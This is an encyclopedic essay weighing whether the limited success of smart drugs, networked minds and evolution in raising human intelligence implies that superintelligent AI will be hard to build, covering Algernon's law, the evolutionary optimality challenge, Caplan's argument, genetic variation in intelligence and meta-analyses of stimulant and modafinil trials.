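# Whether easy gains in intelligence would already have been made through drugs or networked human minds

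## The argument and its premises

People have long looked for ways to become cleverer, with modest results. No drug turns an ordinary adult into a genius. Universities, companies and the internet connect many minds, but no such network thinks as a single, far greater mind would. Some writers draw a lesson from this record for artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that if large gains in intelligence were easy, evolution or human ingenuity would already have achieved them. Since neither has, they conclude that large gains are hard, and that anyone who tries to build a superintelligence (a mind or system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every cognitive field) should expect slow progress.

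In steps, the argument runs:

1. If a large gain in intelligence were easy, evolution or people would have found it and put it to use (the search premise).
2. No drug or network has in fact made people much smarter (the no-gain premise).
3. So large gains in human intelligence are not easy.
4. The difficulty of improving human minds is a guide to the difficulty of improving machine minds (the transfer premise).
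5. So superintelligence will be hard to build.

Step 3 needs another premise. Drugs and networked minds are only two ways of raising intelligence, so their failure shows at most that these two methods offer no easy gains. The general conclusion also requires that genetic changes, implants and schooling have failed or would fail.

The evolutionary half of step 1 has appeared mostly in discussions of "smart drugs", or nootropics. Bostrom (1999), in *Are there smartdrugs?*, a mailing-list message, raised it as a theoretical objection to such drugs and then gave reasons for thinking the objection flawed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, calls a stricter version Algernon's law: any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. Saniotis, Henneberg and colleagues (2014), in *Messing with the mind*, use the brain's evolutionary history to argue against both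 nootropics and brain-machine links. The reasoning often stops at human enhancement. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, reconstructs it as a chain from "higher cognitive performance is better", through "evolution already optimised for it", to the conclusion that research on nootropics has poor prospects, with no mention of machines. Step 4 is a further claim, and a person can fully accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject it.

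### What "easy" and "hard" can mean

A change may be simple to describe, easy to carry out or quick to find, and it can have one of these properties without the others. Selective breeding for intelligence is simple to describe, since it means letting only the highest scorers have children and repeating this each generation. But it would take many generations and a degree of coercion that few societies would accept. Iodised salt is easy to provide but took a long time to find. Children whose diet lacks iodine grow up with lower intelligence, and iodised salt prevents this for a few cents per person per year, yet chemists discovered iodine only in 1811 and large-scale use of the salt began only in the 1920s. A neural network that translates between languages can be quick to find but very complicated. A training program may take weeks, on expensive hardware, to adjust the network's billions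 of numbers until it can translate, and nobody can give a short description of the result.

The search premise is safest when "easy" means quick to find. It is then close to a truism, because evolution or chemists have probably found whatever they could find quickly. But step 5 is about what it would cost engineers to build a machine. The argument therefore shifts from what blind mutation could find to what a rich laboratory could afford, which is a different question.

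In debates about AI, "easy" usually refers to returns on effort. *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a forum post, asks whether each further unit of computing power, labour or money adds about as much ability as the last, or less and less. Its author expects diminishing returns, giving the example of a predictor whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%. Each improvement halves the errors but adds fewer percentage points than the one before. One reply shows that the answer depends heavily on how ability is measured. Suppose someone reasons in a chain of steps and will accept a 10% chance of going wrong somewhere. At 99% accuracy per step, the chain can run to about ten steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it run to about a hundred.

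"Hard" is just as vague. It might mean that superintelligence is impossible, that it is far off, or that it will arrive gradually. The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, mentions a panel of nine AI experts who agreed that superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away". Those are two separate claims, since something inevitable could still be centuries away, and neither settles whether it will arrive gradually. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI, attributes to ten speakers the view that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. It has separate entries for the views that people will build advanced AI step by step and that bottlenecks will prevent an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones and ability rises very fast.

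Even if every premise is true, the numbered argument does not show that further gains in intelligence are impossible, because people do hard things. It shows that they are far off only with an added assumption about spending, since a costly project is finished sooner when more money and talent go into it. Nor does it show that progress would be gradual, because a field can struggle for decades and then advance quickly once one obstacle is removed.

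Some sceptics make a separate claim about the limits of what a superintelligence could do, rather than how hard one would be to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets or the weather, because reliable information runs out.

### What would count as a gain

The no-gain premise is hard to assess without a way to measure gains and a rule for what counts as one. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define cognitive enhancement broadly, as the amplification or extension of core mental capacities by improving internal or external systems for processing information. This definition includes even a notebook. The argument is better served by a narrower sense, in which enhancement raises a mental ability above a person's normal healthy level, while repair restores an ability lost to deficiency,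 illness or tiredness. JanBrauner offers iodine as evidence that simple chemistry can raise intelligence. Iodine can do so, but by repairing the effects of a deficiency. Even a large gain from repair gives little idea of how easily anyone could enhance a healthy person.

The line between correcting a deficit and enhancing cognition is not clear. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, point out that a person with a naturally poor memory might, even after enhancement, remember less than someone with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory is still fairly good. Correcting a shortage that nobody had noticed would also look exactly like an enhancement to whoever did it first.

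People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, from vocabulary to spotting patterns in shapes. Psychologists call the common factor behind this tendency general intelligence, or *g*, and estimate it from the correlations between tests. Koenigshofer (2017) describes it in the usual way, as the ability to reason, think abstractly, use analogies, and apply knowledge to new domains. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points.

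Drug trials mostly report an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

On an IQ test, *d* = 0.2 is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. This conversion holds only for IQ tests. A drug that raises scores for remembering word lists by *d* = 0.2 makes people somewhat better at remembering word lists, but does not give them three points of IQ. A gain in *g* would have to appear across varied tests, including ones the subjects had never practised.

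*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets its target for "strong" enhancement at seven standard deviations above the average. That is 105 IQ points, or 35 times an effect of *d* = 0.2. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would score that high, and only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. No one could calibrate an IQ scale at that level, so the figure is best read as "far above anyone so far".

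### Caplan's version and the replies to it

The economist Bryan Caplan made a short argument of this kind in a 2013 post on Econlib. He was responding to an e-book that collects a debate between the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues over whether AI would improve suddenly in one place or gradually in many. Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would come gradually if it came at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible.

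Caplan gave two reasons. The first was that observation teaches more than imagination, and observation does not show clever creatures making themselves cleverer. High-IQ adults do not get smarter as they age, he wrote, and neither do high-IQ people who spend their careers studying intelligence: "If they can't do it, who can?" The second was that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off, so even a creature that could improve itself repeatedly would make smaller and smaller gains. Neither reason involves drugs or evolution. His evidence for the no-gain premise is the lives of clever people, and he takes the transfer premise for granted.

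His readers gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Some said that people do improve themselves. A commenter called Daublin mentioned learning how to study, rehearse music and listen, and also practising IQ tests. Romeo Stevens counted pencil and paper, computers and competent organisations. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang later made a similar argument in an essay, which described civilisation as the thing that makes itself smarter. Other readers accepted Caplan's observation and explained it. A commenter called jsalvatier wrote that clever people have no powerful way to modify how their brains work, while a machine with access to its own source code would. Another, Carl, made a similar point that people could not yet use genetic engineering on themselves, whereas programmers already rewrite and improve software.

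Caplan's premise is false if people do improve themselves, but if they merely lack access to their own workings, the premise is true and the step from people to machines fails. Stephen Diamond, who noticed this split in the same thread, thought that Caplan had refuted those who say people improve themselves, and that their view was closer to the real reason so many expect superintelligence. He seems right about the refutation where general intelligence is concerned. Daublin's examples are of skill and knowledge, and practice on IQ tests is a textbook case of raising a score without raising *g*. The reply that people lack access to their own workings still stands, though in 2013 it rested on a guess about machines. Source code is readable, but reading a program does not show anyone how to make it more intelligent, and a system whose abilities lie in billions of trained numbers may understand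 itself little better than a person does.

Caplan may also have looked at the wrong people. The mathematician I. J. Good started the debate in 1965 by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group, replaced "machine" with "person" in this argument and asked whether it still worked. Another commenter replied that a wasp might far surpass all other wasps in every intellectual endeavour and still be unable to build a simple computer. Likewise, the cleverest humans might far surpass everyone else and still be unable to improve the brain. Their failure to improve it shows that the threshold for self-improvement, if there is one, is above their level, but not how far above.

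Caplan is right that an intelligence explosion must level off, but as jsalvatier replied, it need not do so near human ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes several places where an explosion might stop. It could reach the limits of intelligence itself, or of what a given stock of resources can support. It could also stall much earlier, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and resume only if someone found a better kind of hardware or algorithm. Caplan's point is consistent with any of these, including ones far beyond human ability.

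Whether the gains shrink on the way is a question of numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) writes *A* for the level of AI technology and *Ȧ* for the amount by which it rises per unit of time. Growth accelerates when

d ln *Ȧ* / d ln *A* > 1

For percentage growth to speed up, a 1% better AI has to raise the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. Better AI raises this figure by adding research capacity, but the figure also falls as ideas get harder to find. If it is between 0 and 1%, percentage growth slows, though each year's gain is still larger than the last. Caplan's prediction of ever smaller gains requires the figure to fall below zero, which diminishing returns alone do not guarantee.

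He closed by saying that he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the same view of the intelligence explosion, describing it as a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in sixty years. A judgment based on what has been observed so far can become outdated.

### The comparison in AI forecasting

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote about smart drugs in 1999, compared human and machine routes to superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its second chapter considers AI, copying a brain's working structure into software, enhancing brains biologically, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to SRG 4's summary, Bostrom concludes that better nutrition offers modest gains, while genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.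 He considers brain implants unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but thinks a large, well-connected system of people might reach it through better communication and incentives and less bureaucratic failure.

Bostrom uses the list to support the opposite of step 5. He argues that the existence of several paths to superintelligence should make us more confident that someone will reach it, because if one path is blocked, others remain. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. If the paths fail for separate reasons, disappointing results from drugs are hardly any evidence about AI. But if they fail for a shared reason, such as intelligence of any kind being hard to increase, each failure should lower expectations for the rest, as the transfer premise asserts. Bostrom calls a system's resistance to being made more intelligent, per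 unit of effort, its recalcitrance, and he does not assume that brains and machines have the same amount of it. He does see a causal link between them, in that cleverer scientists would make faster progress on AI.

Bostrom's doubts about drugs do not extend to machines. In a 2009 interview with Oxford Alumni Magazine, he called himself "fairly skeptical" about the smart drugs then available, but named superintelligent machines among the radical things that might have happened by 2050. He goes further on both points in the book. He finds it implausible, on neurological and evolutionary grounds, that a chemical could dramatically raise a healthy person's intelligence, and he judges the ultimate potential of machine intelligence to be vastly greater than that of any brain.

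## Why evolution may already have taken the simple improvements

Bostrom gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that smart drugs could make people much cleverer. Human ancestors who thought better would, other things being equal, have left more children, and mutations that alter brain chemistry appear in every generation. If a small chemical change could make people much cleverer, a mutation with the same effect should have appeared long ago and spread to everyone. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* similarly argues that a change evolution could have made to the human brain, but did not, must be neutral or harmful for reproduction. So if intelligence is otherwise an advantage, any remaining change that would raise it either has some other drawback or is one that evolution could not have made.

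Perhaps half or more of the possible single-letter changes to the human genome have already occurred in someone. The genome has some 3 billion letters, each of which can change to any of three others, so there are 9 billion possible changes. A newborn carries about 70 new mutations. With 10,000 births per generation, in line with common estimates of the breeding population of early humans, that makes 700,000 mutations per generation and 7 billion over 10,000 generations, or about a quarter of a million years. But most helpful mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in the 1920s that a new mutation that raises reproductive success by a small fraction *s* has a chance of only about 2*s* of lasting. At an advantage of 5% the chance is one in ten, and at 0.1% it is one in 500. The argument is therefore much stronger against simple changes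 with large benefits than against complicated changes or ones with small benefits.

### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) stated both restrictions in *Algernon's Law*, a web page he revised in 1999. The law applies only to enhancements that are "simple" and "major". He took the name from *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

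Yudkowsky argues that because the brain grew enormously in a short evolutionary time, most of its mechanisms are new and not yet so entangled that nothing can change without breaking something else. Further improvement by mutation should therefore be possible. Yet all the major mutations seem to have happened already, and the brain is at a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve. He concludes that if some simple mutation would still give a huge boost to intelligence, its side effects must make it a net disadvantage. The argument's weak point is that he doesn't show that the major mutations are over.

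The same page lists ways around the law. A disadvantage for the genes may be harmless or tolerable to the person. Someone might accept a general loss of ability in exchange for one extraordinary talent, which could let humanity solve problems that nobody could solve before. Engineers could also make several changes at once that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, a combination that evolution would need eons to assemble. Yudkowsky says an engineer should know the law and plan around it, as with Murphy's law.

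The next year, in the mailing-list message *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1997) described three kinds of possible drawback to greater intelligence. It might get a person lynched or make children seem unimportant, an explanation he found too convenient. It might run into a physical limit, such as the width of the hips or the supply of food. Or, as he mainly had in mind, one mental ability might improve only by taking resources from others. He worried that somebody would put a wire into their frontal cortex, turn on the current and expect to become a genius.

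He backed this up with a calculation in which an ability works by searching a tree of possibilities, with one neuron for each end point. A tree with four branches at every step and ten steps of depth needs 4¹⁰ neurons, or about a million. If the ability takes another million neurons from its neighbour, doubling its total, the search gets only half a step deeper, because 4^0.5 = 2. The ability gains 5% in depth, and its neighbour is lost entirely. The calculation shows how such a trade could be a bad one, but it is a poor guide to what extra neurons are worth, since by the same formula, tripling a chimpanzee's brain to about human size would add less than one step.

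The writer Gwern Branwen later expanded the law into an essay, *The Algernon Argument*, and concluded that a healthy young person with an IQ in the 130s has no way to raise their underlying intelligence by 20 points. When readers objected that practice raises IQ scores, gwern (2013) answered in *Algernon's Law*, a Hacker News thread, that practice spoils the test, much as a child spoils a temperature reading by dipping the thermometer in hot chocolate. This answer defends the premise that people currently have no way to make such a gain, but it does not show that evolution is the reason, since people might also have failed for lack of knowledge.

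### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Yudkowsky's exceptions need to be organized before they can help anyone judge a particular drug. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) organized them in *The Wisdom of Nature* by turning the law into a question for anyone who proposes an enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three kinds of answer.

One reason simple improvements may remain is that the trade-offs have changed. Evolution adapted the human body to hunter-gatherer life, and a compromise that was right then may be wrong for people with supermarkets and hospitals. Adjusting a design to new conditions also takes far less skill than creating it. For example, someone who couldn't design a car can still fit it with winter tyres.

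Some simple improvements may also remain available because people value things that selection does not reward. Contraception is a clear example, since no body would evolve an easy way to switch off its own fertility. Changes of this kind can take little skill. Bostrom and Sandberg compare them to a mediocre technician turning a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain.

The remaining answer is that evolution lacked the means. It may have had no access to a material, been stuck at a local optimum, or not had enough time. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, their update of the chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) point out that if evolution could have produced the same effect by another route, its inability to use the proposed method does not explain why it never produced that effect.

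An enhancement that meets the challenge may still fail, because meeting it removes only one reason to expect failure. An enhancement that can't meet it probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed yet.

### The challenge applied to three cases

**A drug that makes the brain burn more energy.** The brain accounts for 2% of body mass but about 20% of energy use. Foragers who were often short of food had to find more of it to fuel any extra thinking. Bostrom and colleagues cite bats as a sign of how much this matters. Species that hunt in open places, where finding prey takes less processing, have smaller brains for their size. There is some evidence that energy supply limits human thinking too. Even brief periods of hard mental effort lower blood glucose by about 5%, and extra glucose improves performance on demanding tasks.

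People would then lack such a brain because food was scarce, which is no longer true for most people in rich countries. Someone who uses 2,200 calories a day spends about 440 of them on the brain. Raising that by a quarter would take another 110 calories, roughly the amount in a banana. The drug therefore meets the challenge, assuming that more energy would improve thinking. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* questions this assumption, arguing that a brain can gain abilities by putting existing tissue to new uses, without using more energy. If better thinking does not need more energy, scarce food cannot explain why people don't already have it, and the drug no longer meets the challenge.

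**A stimulant that replaces sleep.** Caffeine and the wakefulness drug modafinil let people stay awake longer. Cheap food makes it less important to save energy by sleeping, but sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, and nothing about modern life suggests that people can now do without them. Electric light has made extra waking hours more useful than they were on a dark savannah, but the harm from losing sleep is unknown, so the stimulant does not pass the test. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution here, but they treat stimulants taken for concentration differently. Foragers had to notice predators at the edge of vision, while office workers have to focus on one task, so there is a plausible reason why evolution would not already have shifted attention the way such a drug does. This reasoning does not show how well the drugs work in trials.

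**A larger head at birth.** A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Caesarean sections have relaxed this limit. But evolution had another route to a larger brain, which was to extend the period of growth after birth, when human brains do most of their growing. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this didn't happen because a longer childhood was much more dangerous for foragers than it is today, and because growing brains use a lot of energy. A newborn's brain takes about 60% of the body's energy. Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply, more than her pelvis, determines when a baby has to be born. On either view the constraint has weakened, so a larger brain also passes the test.

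Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4. Even if size caused the whole correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger would add only 0.4 × 15 = 6 IQ points. A very large brain, three standard deviations above average, would add 18. So a change can fully meet the challenge and still fall far short of making anyone superintelligent.

### What better memory and attention cost

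If Yudkowsky is right that the main obstacle is trade-offs between abilities, people and animals with unusual minds should show signs of those trade-offs. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig collected such signs in a 2011 paper, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, which covers only brains and drugs. A journalist made the link to machines in Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*, which discussed the paper alongside the idea of uploading minds into computers.

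Hills and Hertwig argue that more of a mental trait can be worse even for the task it serves. Take attention. A person works at something for a time *t*, with rewards that shrink the longer they go on, and then needs a time *T* to switch to something else. If *F*(*t*) is the total reward from one spell of work, the reward per second is

*F*(*t*) ÷ (*t* + *T*)

and it is highest at the moment when the reward from one more second has fallen to this average. In their example switching takes 5 seconds and *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*). The best time to switch is then after about 3 seconds, at a reward of 0.104 per second. Someone who gives up after 1 second gets 0.075, and someone who concentrates for 10 seconds gets 0.067. A drug that lengthens attention would help the first person and make the second worse off. This produces a curve in the shape of an upside-down U, and Hills and Hertwig cite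 several trials in which stimulants helped weak performers and did little for strong ones, or even harmed them.

Gains in one ability can also come at the expense of another. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii for decades and found no limit to his memory, but Shereshevskii complained that he could not remember faces because their expressions kept changing. People with a large working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds) more often fail to hear their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. "Doogie" mice, which geneticists bred to have extra activity in a receptor involved in memory, learned faster but were more sensitive to pain. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* also reports trade-offs between long-term and working memory, and between keeping a memory stable and being able to revise it.

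*Beyond Comorbidity* gives a general reason to expect this pattern. Organisms have limited resources, so a plant can make many small seeds or a few large ones. Some good properties also conflict directly. Bone with more mineral, for example, is stronger under pressure but more brittle. These trade-offs imply that every mind is suboptimal in some respect, but not that every possible improvement must have a serious drawback.

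Hills and Hertwig argue that if two traits both bring diminishing returns, and selection has found the best balance between them, then increasing one must do more harm than good. This is true, but the net loss is small for small changes. Near the top of a smooth curve, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the top, so a shift one tenth as large causes about one hundredth of the loss. The best balance also depends on how much each trait mattered for reproduction. A mathematician who cares a great deal about abstract reasoning and very little about tracking animals can benefit greatly from improving the first at the expense of the second, even if selection would have worked against that change.

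A larger problem with applying these examples to general intelligence is that nearly all of them concern a single skill. The one case about IQ is a proposed link between high average scores and certain inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews. The link is disputed, since chance in a small founding population can explain the diseases without any connection to intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which is the basis for the general factor *g*, whereas a simple trade-off would make people who are better at one worse at another. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* finds a similar pattern across species. Those that rank high for innovation also tend to rank high for tool use and social learning, which suggests few trade-offs among these abilities.

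A defender can reply that this comparison hides the trade-offs. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some people are richer than others, although nobody can spend the same money on both. Some brains may likewise have more resources, such as healthy neurons or good nutrition, even though using those resources for one ability leaves less for another. If so, the trade-offs are real, but brains also differ in overall quality, and the better ones have no obvious disadvantage in return.

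### How strongly selection favoured intelligence

The argument so far depends on the assumption that cleverer ancestors had more surviving children. Biologists can now test a similar assumption in animals by measuring individuals' cognitive abilities, then tracking how long they live and how many young they raise. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, gathered 45 such studies, covering 26 species and 211 relationships between cognitive ability and survival or reproduction. More than 70% of the relationships were not statistically significant. The significant ones were mostly positive, with faster learners and animals with more accurate memories doing better. Significant relationships were more common for general measures of ability than for specific ones.

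If intelligence brings only a slight advantage, selection has acted on it only weakly, and many possible improvements may never have spread. That would weaken the search premise. But the review counts significant results without measuring the size of the effects, and a small study can easily miss a real benefit. Madden and colleagues also note that once every member of a species has a helpful trait, there is no variation left to reveal its value. And 153 of the 211 relationships come from birds. For humans, the fossil record is better evidence. Brains roughly tripled in size over some three million years, even though larger brains use more energy and make childbirth more dangerous. That would be very unlikely unless they had some benefit that outweighed these drawbacks.

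The abilities that evolution favored may not be the ones people now want. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that literacy and formal mathematics are too recent for evolution to have selected for them much, so fairly minor changes to the brain might improve them greatly, perhaps while weakening smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks. That would be a narrower gain than a rise in general intelligence.

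### Local optima and slow change

Evolution keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm, at the time, whatever it might lead to later. The human appendix may be an example. An infected appendix can be fatal without surgery, so people might be better off without one. But a smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily than a larger one, so shrinking it gradually would make matters worse before it made them better. Surgery avoids this problem by removing the whole appendix at once.

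If the appendix can be stuck in this way, so can the brain. There might be much better designs that no series of small, useful steps would reach. This is consistent with Algernon's law, which covers only simple changes, because a local optimum is a design that no small change improves. Defenders of the law can make a stronger argument about drugs. A pill turns an existing chemical signal up or down rather than redesigning the brain, and mutations have been adjusting the same signals for millions of years, so the possibility of better designs gives little reason to expect better pills.

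Evolution may not have had time to make every simple improvement. In the discussion of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, one commenter objects that the argument assumes a steady state, when human conditions have kept changing and people may have been in an arms race in which each gain in cunning made further gains worth having. Selection also works slowly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. That is longer than they assume our ancestors lived in the conditions they were adapted to.

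They describe this mutation as recessive, meaning it affects only people who inherit two copies, but the figure fits a mutation in which each copy helps. In that case, the number of generations is (1/*s*) × ln(0.9999/0.0001), or about 9,200 when *s* is 0.001. A truly recessive mutation would need around ten million generations, because almost nobody would have two copies at first. This correction strengthens their point, since a mildly useful mutation that arose 50,000 years ago could still be rare today.

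A defender would answer that slow spread is a problem only for small advantages. With a 5% advantage, the same calculation gives 184 generations, or under 5,000 years. The ability to digest milk as an adult spread widely among some herding peoples in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years. A mutation that made people dramatically more intelligent, with no serious drawback, should have spread at least as well if great intelligence benefited foragers as much as milk benefited herders. It is far from certain that it did, given the evidence from animals.

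### Penicillin and caffeine

Another objection is that if "evolution would have done it already" were a sound reason to doubt smart drugs, it would have been an equally sound reason to doubt antibiotics, and even writing. Penicillin would have saved many lives before modern medicine, but humans never evolved to make it. Nor do people produce their own caffeine when they are tired. The human body has only ever made a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible chemicals.

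This argument refutes the claim that evolution has found every useful substance, but penicillin and caffeine are less alike than they look. Penicillin attacks the cell walls of bacteria. A mould makes it using several enzymes in sequence, and a human lineage would have had to acquire all of them before getting any benefit. Penicillin also doesn't improve any human organ, so it does not contradict the idea that the organs were already well adjusted.

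Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. The body could get the same effect without caffeine by making fewer of these receptors, and mutations that reduce the number of a receptor are common. Because this other route was open, the condition set by Bostrom and colleagues implies that the body's lack of caffeine does not explain why people become sleepy. The likely explanation is that sleepiness is useful.

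The defender can therefore concede that penicillin is an exception and still apply the argument to most substances sold as nootropics, because they act on signalling systems that genes can already adjust. The argument may not cover drugs whose benefit depends on choosing when to take them, since evolution may never have had an equivalent. A person can take caffeine only before a night shift, for example, while a mutation that removes receptors works all the time. However, such a drug would help only on particular occasions and would not make anyone permanently cleverer.

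### Why intelligence still varies

A large part of the variation in intelligence is genetic. If selection had settled on the best version of every gene that affects intelligence, everybody would carry those versions, and people would differ only through upbringing and chance. Some people inherit much better versions than others, and most of them do not seem to suffer for it. This is evidence against the view that the human brain is already as good as evolution could make it.

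One explanation is mutation-selection balance. New mutations keep damaging genes, and selection removes the damage only gradually, so every population carries a stock of slightly harmful variants. If a gene mutates at a rate *u* per generation, and each copy of the damaged version reduces its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *c*, the damaged version settles at a frequency of about

*q* = *u* ÷ *c*

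Suppose that each generation, harmful mutations damage 1 in 100,000 copies of a gene, and that carrying a damaged copy reduces a person's expected number of children by 1%. Then about one copy in a thousand will be damaged once new mutations and selection balance. If 10,000 genes affect the brain, and each person has two copies of each, the average person carries 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20 damaged copies. By chance, some people will have 12 and others 28. If each one lowers intelligence a little, people will differ in intelligence, and those differences will run in families. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a trait can vary considerably even under constant selection.

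The rival explanation is that the variants have mixed effects. A version of a gene that helps reasoning might harm something else, such as resistance to disease or to a poor childhood diet, so selection favours neither version for long. Branwen has leaned towards this view, which fits Algernon's law well. Some genes do work this way. Members of one family with a mutation in the gene *RIMS1* scored unusually well on verbal tests, but the mutation gradually destroyed their sight.

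If high intelligence comes mostly from having few harmful mutations, people could in principle have much more of it without any hidden drawback, but if it reflects a series of compromises, each gain makes some other trait worse.

Genetic studies give the mutation account substantial but incomplete support. Ganna and colleagues reported in 2016 that people with very rare mutations that disrupt important genes had, on average, slightly less education, and that the effect was stronger for genes active in the brain. In 2018 Hill and colleagues estimated from data on Scottish families that over half of the genetic variation in intelligence comes from variants that standard gene chips detect poorly, many of them rare. Mutation-selection balance predicts both results, because selection keeps harmful variants rare. However, older fathers pass on more new mutations, yet Swedish data have shown no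 clear drop in their sons' intelligence. This is weak evidence against the account, since most new mutations fall in parts of the genome where they do nothing. A large share of the variation also comes from common variants with tiny effects, which may persist because selection barely affects them.

Some evidence also suggests that selection had not finished. Bostrom and colleagues mention two genes involved in brain growth whose newer versions seemed to have spread, one within the last 37,000 years and the other within the last 5,800, but later tests found that people with those versions were no more intelligent. Broader evidence comes from ancient DNA. In 2024 Akbari and colleagues compared thousands of genomes from western Eurasia covering the last 14,000 years and found that variants linked today with higher scores on intelligence tests had become more common, though it is harder to know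 what effects those variants had on Neolithic farmers.

A defender of Algernon's law can accept all of this, because no common variant accounts for as much as 1% of the differences between people in intelligence, and so nothing in the genetic evidence looks like a simple change with a major effect. The evidence does rule out the stronger claim that the brain cannot be improved without a matching loss. Some of the possible improvement probably lies in correcting thousands of small genetic faults, which differ from person to person. Parents who choose among embryos can already make limited use of these differences, but no pill could correct all the faults.

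## What drugs do for the thinking of healthy people

If the evolutionary argument is right, drugs should do little for a healthy brain. Researchers have tested this by giving some volunteers a drug and others a placebo, and comparing their scores on mental tests. Several drugs raise some scores, on average by about a fifth of a standard deviation or less. The gains are mainly in memory and attention, and few trials test reasoning.

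### How the main drugs act

Nerve cells pass signals by releasing chemicals that attach to receptors on neighbouring cells. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy, but the adenosine is still there, so tiredness returns when the caffeine wears off.

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both drugs act on dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and keeping attention on a goal, and on noradrenaline, which is involved in alertness. A cell that has released dopamine normally pumps it back in quickly. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, explain that methylphenidate blocks this pump, so the dopamine acts for longer. Amphetamine also blocks the pump and makes cells release more dopamine.

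Scientists understand less well how modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, keeps people awake. It blocks the dopamine pump only weakly. The review *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015) lists indirect effects on several other chemicals, including orexin and histamine, which both promote wakefulness.

Creatine, a supplement popular with weightlifters, is supposed to help thinking by supplying the brain with energy. Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP, and a burst of activity can use it up faster than they make it. Phosphocreatine, which is creatine carrying a phosphate group, can quickly turn spent ATP back into ATP. Taking creatine should increase the brain's store of phosphocreatine, as it does in muscle.

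### Average gains in rested people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of the three prescription drugs in adults who had slept normally. The effects are in standard deviations (*d*).

| Drug | Studies | Average effect (95% interval) | Tests with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
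| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42, inhibitory control 0.27 |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating 0.28 |
| Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

Updating means replacing old items in working memory with new ones, and inhibitory control means holding back an automatic response. If these had been IQ tests, the average gains would have been about 3 points for methylphenidate and 2 for modafinil. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect for modafinil, 0.10.

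In Roberts and colleagues' figures, amphetamine has the same average effect as methylphenidate, but from fewer studies with more scattered results, so the interval is wider and includes zero. These figures don't support their conclusion that amphetamine does nothing for cognition and that researchers can probably stop studying it for this purpose. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva and colleagues, 2015) combined the two drugs in a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 1,409 people. It found gains of 0.20 in both inhibitory control and short-term memory for events, and 0.45 in memory after a delay. It also found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals print successful trials more readily than unsuccessful ones.

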